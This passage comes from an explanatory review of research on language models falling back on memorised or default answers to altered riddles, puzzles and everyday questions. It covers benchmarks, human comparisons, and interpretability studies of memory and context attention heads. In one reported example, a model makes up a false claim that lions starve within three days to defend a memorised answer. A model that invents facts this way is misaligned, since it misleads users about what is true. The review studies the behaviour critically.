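Fascendini and colleagues sorted answers differently, by whether the model had taken the riddle at face value or looked for a trick. Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved a trick. This shows that the models were following a default, but not which kind. The researchers' categories don't separate memorised answers, such as saying the cowboy's horse is called Sunday, from newly invented puns, which follow a learned rule of thumb that riddles have tricks.

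### The same easy question in new words

To find out whether the familiar wording was to blame, Malek and colleagues tested reworded versions of the 64 altered puzzles whose answer was a number or a fixed category, as in the earlier test that replaced chameleons with football fans. They had o1 and a Gemini Flash model do the rewording and then checked it themselves. These are the percentages of puzzles each model solved.

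| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did better on the reworded puzzles, by between 5 and 19 points. They could evidently handle the logic of many questions that they got wrong in the familiar wording. For o3 the alteration did no harm at all on this subset. (Scores on the originals are lower here than in the hand-marked results, by more than the choice of puzzles could explain, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared directly.)

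The way the researchers selected the puzzles weakens this control. They kept an altered puzzle if large models got it wrong, but they kept a reworded one only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Models would therefore probably have scored higher on the reworded set even if wording made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took no part in the rewriting and still gained six and eight points, but a puzzle that one model can solve is likely to be easier for other models too.

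A useful check would have been to reword the original puzzles too, and to keep every version. If models solve the originals partly from memory, their scores should drop when the wording changes, even though the puzzles are just as hard.

### Better-known riddles and their altered twins

Fascendini and colleagues found stronger evidence that memory is involved by measuring how well each model could reproduce each riddle. They gave the model the first 40% of a real riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They scored the continuation from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words it shared, in the same order, with the real text. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo) almost word for word. For some of the other riddles, no model could do this.

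The researchers then asked whether knowing a riddle well went with solving it, and with solving its altered twin. They expressed the results as odds ratios. If the probability of a right answer is p, the odds are

odds = p / (1 − p)

so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The odds ratio here is the number by which the odds are multiplied when a model's recall of a riddle is one standard deviation higher, which is a typical-sized difference in these data. For real riddles it was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.84. For their altered twins it was 0.76, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.90.

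Applied to the average scores, these ratios mean that better recall would raise accuracy on a real riddle from about 85% to about 89% and lower accuracy on its twin from about 51% to about 44%. This result is persuasive because the two effects go in opposite directions. If better recall were just a sign of a more capable model or an easier pair of riddles, it should go with higher scores on both versions.

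The same pattern appears when we compare whole models, with one large exception. The second column shows the share of real riddles that each model could complete almost word for word.

| Model | Recalled (%) | Real riddles solved (%) | Altered riddles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
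| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

The three models that recalled the fewest riddles all solved more than half of the altered ones. Five of the other six solved fewer than half, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on real riddles but worst on altered ones. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones, so a model can have memorised a riddle and still solve an altered version of it.

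The odds ratios are correlations, and the effect is modest, a drop of seven points compared with the 34-point gap between real and altered riddles. However, the test measures memory for a riddle's wording, and a model may well remember that the horse is called Sunday without being able to recite the text. The learned rule that riddles have tricks could also explain part of the gap, and it would affect even riddles the model had never seen.

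### People make the opposite mistake

Fascendini and colleagues gave the same riddles to 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person wrote answers to three real riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit. People did much worse than the models on the real riddles, solving 50.5%, but much better on the altered ones, solving 80.5%.

People have a default here too. They read the riddle literally in 63% of their answers, which is the right way to read an altered riddle. Some of their correct answers may therefore be accidental, given by people who would have read any riddle literally, so those answers don't by themselves show that people read the question and models don't.

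This can't be the whole explanation, because people did adjust when a riddle was altered. They looked for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles and only 11.6% of the altered ones, a difference of about 52 points. The models also adjusted, but less than people did. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, a difference of 33 points.

The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because the researchers excluded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle. That makes sense in a study of reasoning, but it removed the people most likely to make the models' mistake. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse is called Sunday" before noticing that the cowboy left on Monday. To find out whether people are less prone to this mistake, an experimenter would have to teach them the original riddles before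 testing them on the altered ones.

### Did the models take the change for a typing error?

In another RoR-Bench problem, two cars set off from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must find how many hours pass before they meet. In the original, they drive towards each other and meet after 300 ÷ 130, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. But someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably thinks they will, so a helpful reader might decide the writer had made a mistake and answer 2.3 hours.

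If models were treating the alteration as a slip, the old answer would come from working out, perhaps quite sensibly, what the person wanted to know, rather than from a fallback. Much of the evidence so far is compatible with this explanation. Rewording an altered puzzle removes its resemblance to a famous one, and with it any reason to suspect a slip. A model that knows a riddle by heart is also better able to notice a word that seems wrong and "correct" it. The explanation therefore predicts both the better scores on reworded puzzles and the opposite odds ratios.

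To test this, Yan and colleagues put an instruction before each problem saying that the problem contained no mistakes and that the model should follow its literal meaning. Scores on the altered problems rose by only about five points on average, which left them 47 points below the scores on the originals without the instruction. The instruction also lowered scores on the originals by about three points, so the gap was about 44 points when both versions included it.

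The averages combine very different results from individual models. o1's score on the altered problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, while Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S got slightly worse. Gemini 2.0 Pro became so literal that its score on the *original* problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Asked whether a game with coins was fair, it replied that the problem had not defined fairness. This model, at least, clearly did not ignore the instruction, yet it solved only 31.9% of the altered problems.

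Yan and colleagues also tried showing the model the original problem with its solution, then the altered problem, again with the instruction to read literally. This makes it harder to mistake the altered problem for a misprint of the original, although the example could also encourage the model to copy the old solution. Nine leading models improved by an average of 12.5 points over their unaided scores on the altered problems. o1 scored highest, at 49.4%, still far below its 86.1% on the originals.

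Mukhopadhyay and colleagues print a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle, which all "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. In the original puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random, and the probability that two of them collide is 3/4. If they all go clockwise, it is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, and one of them wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This is what the objection describes, but it is also a reasonable response to an odd phrase, since nobody can pick randomly from one option.

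Another puzzle in the same paper suggests the opposite. A condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original puzzle, the lions haven't eaten for three *years*, so they are dead. One model chose the lions and explained that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. If it had assumed that "days" was a mistake for "years", it would have had no reason to argue that three days is long enough to starve a lion. Instead, it read the altered detail and made up a false fact to support the old answer.

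These results suggest that the objection explains only a small part of the gap. Instructing models to read literally closed about a tenth of the gap on average, and about a fifth for o1. The true share could be larger, because a model might keep correcting supposed slips even after being told not to. But that habit would no longer serve the person's request, so it would itself be close to a default.

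Fascendini and colleagues consider the related defence that expecting a trick is statistically rational, because nearly every question that looks like a riddle has one. This explains well why the models have the habit, but it doesn't show that they checked whether this particular riddle had a trick, which they would have to do to work out the answer.

### Altered puzzles with more than one good answer

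Some of the altered puzzles are not very good questions, which may inflate the gap. In RoR-Bench, 32 of the 158 altered text problems have no solution, and these are the ones a charitable reader would be most tempted to repair. o1 recognised only 13.8% of them as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.1%. But they don't account for much of the overall result. Without them, o1's score on the altered problems rises from 29.9% to only about 34%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 22.7% to about 28%.

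Translation can introduce further ambiguity. In English, the two cars in the altered problem travel "in opposite directions". Cars driving towards each other also travel in opposite directions, as GPT-4.5 wrote when Yan and colleagues tried this version. The Chinese wording, literally "back to back", is clearer, and the scores above come from the Chinese problems.

In one Phantom Recall puzzle, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot day in heavy rain. The dog crosses without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers acknowledge that a frozen river is another plausible explanation, although the hot day makes it unlikely. Their scoring still accepted only the official answer. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the choice. The rewritten version of this puzzle asks whether it is more likely that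 the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

Fascendini and colleagues dealt with this problem more systematically. They had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but some riddles had other logically valid answers, so they accepted those too. For example, a model could say that the cowboy left on a Monday and that his horse is called Sunday. The figures of 84.9% and 50.7% already count such answers as correct, so alternative answers of the kind they listed can't explain the gap.

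Many of their altered riddles also still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a puzzle even when there is none, as with someone who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday. A listener who assumes that people ask questions for a reason might look for a trick. The human results help answer this objection, because people read the same misleading question and still gave a literal answer most of the time. They help less against the typing-error objection, since people who don't know the original riddle have nothing to correct the altered one to.

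### Has the gap closed by late 2026?

The early results for models that reason at length were mixed. o3 had the smallest drop on Unpuzzles and the highest score on Phantom Recall. But on RoR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 25.1% of the altered problems with long reasoning and 26.8% without it. *The Riddle Riddle* included newer models but tested every model without extended reasoning, so Claude Opus 4.6's 34.6% doesn't show how it would have done with time to check its answer.

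In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested newer models with extended reasoning on 100 short questions where the usual answer is misleading. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 74.0%, each only about three points higher than without it. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%, so most of the newer models' improvement didn't come from reasoning for longer. The questions mostly test learned rules of thumb, not memorised answers, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

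Models have since caught up with people, or nearly so, on SimpleBench, a similar test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, some of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The project has now crossed out the statement on its website that people outperform every model.

The latest results come from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, which Google published in November. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right consistently across a family, the same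 five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Scattered errors would produce most of the drop from about 97% to 85.8%, so it shouldn't be read as the gap between original and altered puzzles. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each question right would get all four in a family right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The exam also varies its own seed questions instead of altering famous puzzles, so there is usually no well-known answer for a model to fall back on. Of the wrong answers, 73% were failures of visual perception, which have little to do with remembering an old solution.

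These results make it likely that the gap has narrowed a lot for the best models, at least on short written questions. They don't show that it has closed, because none of these studies gave altered versions of famous puzzles to a late-2026 model with extended reasoning. That test would now need new alterations, because Unpuzzles and RoR-Bench have been public since 2025 and a model that saw them in training could solve the altered puzzles from memory too.

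## What happens inside a model when recall competes with the prompt?

When a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, it is following its memory instead of the prompt, which supports a different answer. Researchers have studied this kind of competition inside models, mostly with prompts simpler than a puzzle, such as one that states a single false fact. They have found components that favour the memorised answer and others that favour the answer in the prompt. They know much less about how irrelevant text affects the balance between them.

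### The parts involved

A model represents each token in the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component do the adding, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*. *Attention heads* bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, while *feed-forward layers* process each token's vector separately. Leaving out some details, the vector h after layer l is

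h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from that layer's attention heads and m(l) from its feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the vector is a sum, researchers can compute logits from a single head's contribution alone, which shows roughly which words that head made more or less likely. This method can mislead, particularly in the early layers, so researchers also change the head's output and check whether the model's answer changes.

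### One false capital

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others. In the Poland example, "Warsaw" is the memorised answer and "London" is the answer in the prompt. Either answer is defensible, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should accept the false statement.

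Both answers have to reach the final token, where the model produces its reply. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers add facts about Poland to the vector for "Poland", and that attention heads in later layers carry the relevant fact to that final token. Other heads carry "London" there from the false statement. The city with the higher logit is the more likely answer.

The researchers examined all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4b, a small open model. They picked out a *memory head*, which favoured the memorised capitals, and a *context head*, which favoured the ones in the prompt. They then multiplied the output of each of these two heads by a constant. Before any change, the model gave the prompt's capital 26% of the time and the memorised one 43% of the time. Turning the memory head down raised the prompt's share to 86.2% and cut the memorised share to 4%. Turning it up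 raised the memorised share only to 50%. Turning the context head up raised the prompt's share by about 12 percentage points and lowered the memorised share by about 20.

The most dramatic of these results came from setting the constant for the memory head to −0.7, which reversed the head's output instead of just weakening it, so the head pushed against Warsaw. This shows that one head can decide the answer, but it probably exaggerates how much the unaltered head contributed to recall.

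The name "memory head" is also too broad. The head mostly promoted words related to geography. When Yu and colleagues tried the same change on other kinds of fact, both memorised answers and answers from the prompt became less common.

### How recall can win by suppressing its rival

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the false answer 96% of the time. Two of its attention heads provided about 70% of the heads' total support for the true answer over the false one. Both drew mainly on the word "Google" and lowered its logit, whereas the researchers had expected such heads to draw on the word "iPhone" and promote "Apple".

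When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the true answer won 50% of the time instead of 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised its share from 30% to 50%. A memorised answer can therefore win without the memory itself getting stronger, if something weakens the answer in the prompt. A distractor might also weaken it.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study by Ortu and colleagues. They found that GPT-2 knew only about half of the facts in its test set, which Ortu and colleagues had meant to limit to facts it knew. After they removed the others, the main pattern held in both models. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, however, influence was less concentrated in a few attention heads, and adjusting the most influential ones raised the share of true answers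 only from 15% to 22%.

The choice of facts had also made the original result look stronger than it was. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about cars or electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Boosting the two heads made the true answer win for these topics and for internet and telecoms, but not for the others.

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 was responding to the word "Redefine". When they replaced it with "Fact Check", the model repeated the false answer slightly more often. When they replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), true answers rose from about 5% to about 50%. GPT-2 had apparently been completing a repeated sentence, largely regardless of the instruction. An answer taken from the prompt can therefore fit the instruction by accident, just as a memorised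 answer can.

### Better-known facts are harder to override

How strongly a model has learned a fact affects whether it gives the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. Yu and colleagues found that Pythia models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that appeared more often in the training text. Larger models also gave the memorised answer more often than smaller ones.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found a similar pattern in much larger models, with an important condition. He tested 450 factual questions and estimated how well known each subject was from visits to its Wikipedia page. In one version, a false statement came just before the question. In another, the model answered the question first, and a "new source" then contradicted its answer. These are the percentages of answers that followed the false statement, for the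 least-known and best-known thirds of the subjects.

| Model | Statement alone, little known | Statement alone, well known | After answering, little known | After answering, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

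With the false statement alone, only Llama resisted it much more for well-known subjects, but four of the five models did so after they had already given an answer. The second test doesn't measure memory alone, because the model can copy its earlier answer from the prompt. Those earlier answers were also often wrong (the models got between 40% and 62% right without any false statement), and a model may give up a poor guess more easily than a fact it knows.

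Instructions made a larger difference than fame. GPT-5.5 followed the false statement every time when instructed to use only the document, but only 6.1% of the time when instructed to use its own knowledge. DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time under the second instruction. The study looked only at answers, so it doesn't show whether these models contain anything like Pythia's memory and context heads.

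### Does one direction separate reasoning from recall?

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They propose that a position along one line in the residual stream governs whether a model reasons or recalls. To find this direction, they ran a model on questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and on questions that need recall, such as the capital of the USA. They recorded the vector at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

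r(l) = mean of h(l) over reasoning questions − mean of h(l) over recall questions

They could then move any question's vector along this direction:

h′(l) = h(l) + α r(l)

A positive α moves the vector towards the average reasoning question, and a negative α moves it towards the average recall question. If vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for recall, then r would be (2, 0). An α of 0.5 would change a vector of (1.2, 0.7) to (2.2, 0.7), moving the first number towards the reasoning average and leaving the second unchanged.

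The researchers tried this on four models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Moving Llama3-8B towards reasoning raised its score on a school arithmetic test from 49.0% to 53.1%, and on the reasoning questions in a broad academic test from 24.2% to 33.5%. Moving it towards recall raised its score on the academic test's recall questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. Other gains were much smaller, such as 1.1 points for Mistral-7B on the arithmetic test. The researchers chose the sign of α according to the type of question, so these results don't show that a model can recognise for itself which way to move.

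The researchers corrected one error, unexpectedly, by moving Llama3-8B towards recall. The question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed v. The model had reasoned its way to v/4. After the change it answered v, which is correct because the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency.

The main difficulty is that Hong and colleagues built the direction by comparing different questions, not different ways of answering the same question, so it might represent the type of question rather than how the model answers it. Their best evidence against this is an experiment with GSM-Symbolic, which takes school arithmetic problems and changes the numbers. When they moved the models away from reasoning, scores fell further on the changed problems than on the originals. A difference in topic can't explain this, because the two sets cover the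 same kinds of problem. We would expect this result if the models partly remembered the originals.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, also questioned whether the direction survives further training. He measured it in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and in a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on arithmetic. He then compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged 0.453 across layers, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees, and its lowest value was 0.17.

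The later version still separated the two groups of questions almost perfectly, but along a different direction, so researchers would need to measure the direction again after training. Nabi used only 400 questions and didn't test whether the old direction could still change the trained model's answers. He also found that a simple program using only the words in the questions sorted 96% of them correctly, which makes it more plausible that the direction partly reflects vocabulary or subject matter.

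### Memorising and reasoning can grow together

Even if there is a single line between reasoning and recall, a model that memorises more doesn't necessarily reason less. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that she and Ben are both knaves. A knight couldn't say this, so Ann is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, which makes Ben a knight.

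The researchers trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then altered the puzzles slightly so that the answers changed. They measured memorisation with the formula

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the alteration. If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100 and still solves 45 of those when they are altered, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45.

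Scattered errors also raise this score, so it doesn't measure memory alone. A model that remembers nothing and has an independent 70% chance of solving any puzzle would score 21% (0.7 × 0.3). But scores were generally higher on puzzles from training than on new ones, which points to memory. On training puzzles with eight people, scores reached about 50%. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models solved almost none of the puzzles.

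Yet the same training made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually helped with other numbers too, even when the training examples gave only the answers and no reasoning. As Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, the model became less likely to fail the altered version of a puzzle it had solved. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that failure rate. If accuracy rises from 40% to 100% while the failure rate falls from 70% to 50%, the score still rises from 0.28 to 0.50.

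So a model that gives the memorised answer to an altered puzzle may still be able to solve it. It may have learned both the old answer and a method that would produce the right one, but given the old answer this time. This leaves open how a distractor affects which of the two the model uses.

### How irrelevant text could tip the balance

One possibility is *attention dilution*, in which irrelevant tokens take attention away from the relevant ones. An attention head gives each available token a score s, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

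weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

Suppose one relevant token scores 4 points higher than every irrelevant token. With 50 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets about 52% of the weight, but with 3,000 it gets less than 2%. It would then need a lead of about 8 points to keep its 52%. A trained head may well produce such a lead, so the formula shows how dilution could happen but not how much occurs.

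If dilution leaves less information about the particular question at the final token, the model should be more likely to fall back on an answer that needs little of that information. This would favour base-rate answers most, because they depend only on the type of question. It would favour memorised answers less reliably, because attention heads also have to carry the stored fact to the end of the prompt. Dilution can't explain all the accuracy lost with long prompts, because Levy and colleagues saw accuracy fall even when the extra text only repeated the relevant paragraphs.

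*Contextual entrainment*, in which a model becomes more likely to use a token in its answer if that token appears anywhere in the prompt, leads to a different prediction. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found this effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even when the added text was a single random word such as "Promotion". The added word's probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, though it usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

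Entrainment should lead to capture, because it favours words from the distractor, but it rarely changes the answer to easy questions. In a test with capital cities, the average logit gap between the correct and distracting answers fell from 10.76 to 7.69 in Llama-3.1-8B, which still means odds of about 2,200 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, down from 47,000 to 1. The effect should matter more when a model is already unsure. It could also look like fallback if the distractor contains the default answer, such as the word "walk" in a question about whether to walk or drive.

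Niu and colleagues used an automatic search to find a small set of attention heads whose removal weakened entrainment. For capital cities, the search found 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. Switching them off widened the gap to 13.20 with the distractor still in the prompt, and did little harm to the model's other abilities. Other types of fact involved different but partly overlapping sets of heads.

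In one of their examples, the model is told that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. It ranked Abuja first among its possible answers, Berlin second and Moscow fourth. Berlin isn't in the prompt, so the irrelevant sentence seems to have led the model to recall a fact about Germany. With the 36 heads switched off, Berlin fell to 53rd place and Moscow to 68th. If Berlin had come first, this would still have been closer to capture than to fallback, because the recalled fact relates to the distractor rather than the question.

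### From a distractor to a memorised answer

In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered the same way from memory, then supplied a passage supporting a different answer. As they added more irrelevant text around the passage, the models, especially Llama-3.1-8B, gave their memorised answers more often. Because the researchers knew the default answers in advance, this is clearer evidence of fallback than the growing preference for "False" that Levy and colleagues observed. But they counted only answers that matched either the passage or the model's memory, so the results don't show how often the models made other errors.

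Fu and colleagues also tested a technique that helps models find information in long prompts. It worked when the prompt contained the answer, reducing the risk of fallback. But when the prompt contained only irrelevant text and the model had to rely on memory, the technique increased the risk of capture, where the model takes a wrong answer from that text.

Irrelevant text doesn't always make a model rely on memory. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first checked that models could recall certain facts, then asked questions that depended on those facts, with some added text. On scientific questions, every model failed to use the facts it could recall in more than 60% of cases. The same tendency appeared whether the added text contradicted the fact, supplied part of the answer or was irrelevant.

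These results may differ because the experiments set different tasks. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the prompt contains an answer, and irrelevant text can make it harder to find. In Cheng and colleagues' irrelevant-text condition, the prompt contains no answer, but the text's presence may lead the model to look for one there. Their questions also offered "unknown" as an option, so a distractor might switch the model from one default, answering from memory, to another, saying that it doesn't know.

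None of these studies traces how a distractor leads to a memorised answer inside a model. Fu and colleagues observed the change in answers but didn't examine the model's internals. Niu and colleagues did, but they studied how a distractor promotes its own content. Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues located heads involved in recall, but they used false statements about the fact in question rather than distractors. It is unclear whether anyone has yet traced the full process.

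To connect them, a researcher would need a prompt where adding irrelevant text changes the model's answer from the correct one to a known default, even though the added text doesn't contain that default. Comparing each head's contribution with and without the irrelevant text could show whether support for the correct answer weakened or support for the default grew. Restoring the original contributions, a few heads at a time, would show which changes altered the answer.

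## How often is a right answer only the default?

Most of the studies so far looked at defaults that gave wrong answers, since those show up as errors. When the default happens to be right, the answer looks like one the model worked out. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change the question so that the default becomes wrong and see whether the model changes its answer. The best evidence of this kind comes from research that began with a question about a car wash.

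### Why "drive" is ambiguous

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, requiring each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. *The Model Says Walk* reports that only five of the 53 answered correctly across repeated trials.

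Those five models may have said "drive" without realising that the car had to be there. A model would give the same answer if it had learned that driving is the safer recommendation, and a newer model could have memorised the answer after the question became famous.

A model that works out whether the trip requires the car and one that habitually recommends driving both answer the original question correctly. If the person instead wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the first model should answer "walk", while the second will still answer "drive".

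Psychologists have the same difficulty when they test people. Ferreira, Soro and colleagues (2022), in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, studied problems that people are supposed to solve by considering how common different groups are. The standard problems can't distinguish people who apply this rule only where it fits from people who apply it everywhere, so the researchers wrote versions in which the group sizes were irrelevant. Judging by their speed and confidence, people often felt torn between the rule and their intuition even in these versions.

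### Moving the car wash further away

*The Model Says Walk* first examined seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. The researchers placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and at each distance compared the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means walking is the more likely answer, a negative score means driving is, and zero means the two are equally likely. The researchers also asked about going for coffee, which doesn't require a car, at the same distances.

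In all seven models, the car-wash score fell as the distance grew, along a curve much like the one for coffee but lower. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model. The need for the car therefore counted against walking without ruling it out. If it had settled the answer, distance would have made no difference and the score would have stayed below zero.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
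|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that recommended driving at short distances, and it did so because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, not because it responded unusually strongly to the need for the car. At 10 metres, it favoured walking to the coffee shop by only about 2.5 to 1. The need for the car lowered its score for walking by 3.0, enough to favour driving by about 8 to 1. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell further, by 3.7, but it started much higher, so that model still favoured walking by about 11 to 1.

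GPT-OSS-120B's success on the car wash question also didn't carry over to similar questions. The same researchers wrote a broader set of 500 prompts, including many in which some object has to be at the destination. The model answered only 31.7% of these correctly, the second-lowest score of 14 models.

The result covers only preferences measured immediately after the question, before the models could write out any reasoning. The gap between the curves also varies with distance. In Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9, so the car-wash curve is flatter than the coffee curve. A correlation doesn't show this because it ignores steepness. The need for the car therefore weakened the effect of distance in some models but never removed it.

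One of the two follow-up scenarios is also questionable. Someone with a flat tyre is going to a tyre shop 80 metres away, and the researchers count "drive" as correct. Many people would hesitate to drive on a flat tyre, and the researchers' own list of constraints includes it as an example of something you can't do. The other follow-up, about filling a car with petrol, doesn't have this problem and gave much the same result as the car wash.

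An irrelevant detail can influence a model even when the model answers correctly at every value of that detail. In another test, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the person needed. Five of six models rejected that shop at every price, but the strength of their preference still varied with the price.

### One hundred scenarios in two versions

The distance test requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. To test more models, the researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios that each offer two actions. Each scenario has one version in which an unstated constraint makes one action necessary, and another in which a small edit removes the constraint and makes the other action better. For example, one scenario involves a couch too heavy to carry, and the edit changes "couch" to "lamp".

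The edits had to be small, because a model might respond to differences between the versions other than the constraint. In the researchers' earlier set of 500 prompts, the versions with and without a constraint differed in length by about ten words on average. In CORE-100 they differ by two words at most.

Five people judged each version, and an action counted as correct only if at least four of them preferred it. The researchers also excluded scenarios in which both actions remained acceptable. Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between options A and B.

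Call the action that the constraint requires the *constrained action*, even when the constraint is absent. Let pA be the rate at which a model chooses it when the constraint applies, and pR the rate when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A model that always answers correctly has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always chooses the constrained action has S = 0, even though it gets every question right when the constraint applies. A model that never chooses that action also has S = 0. The results contain small discrepancies due to rounding.

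| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
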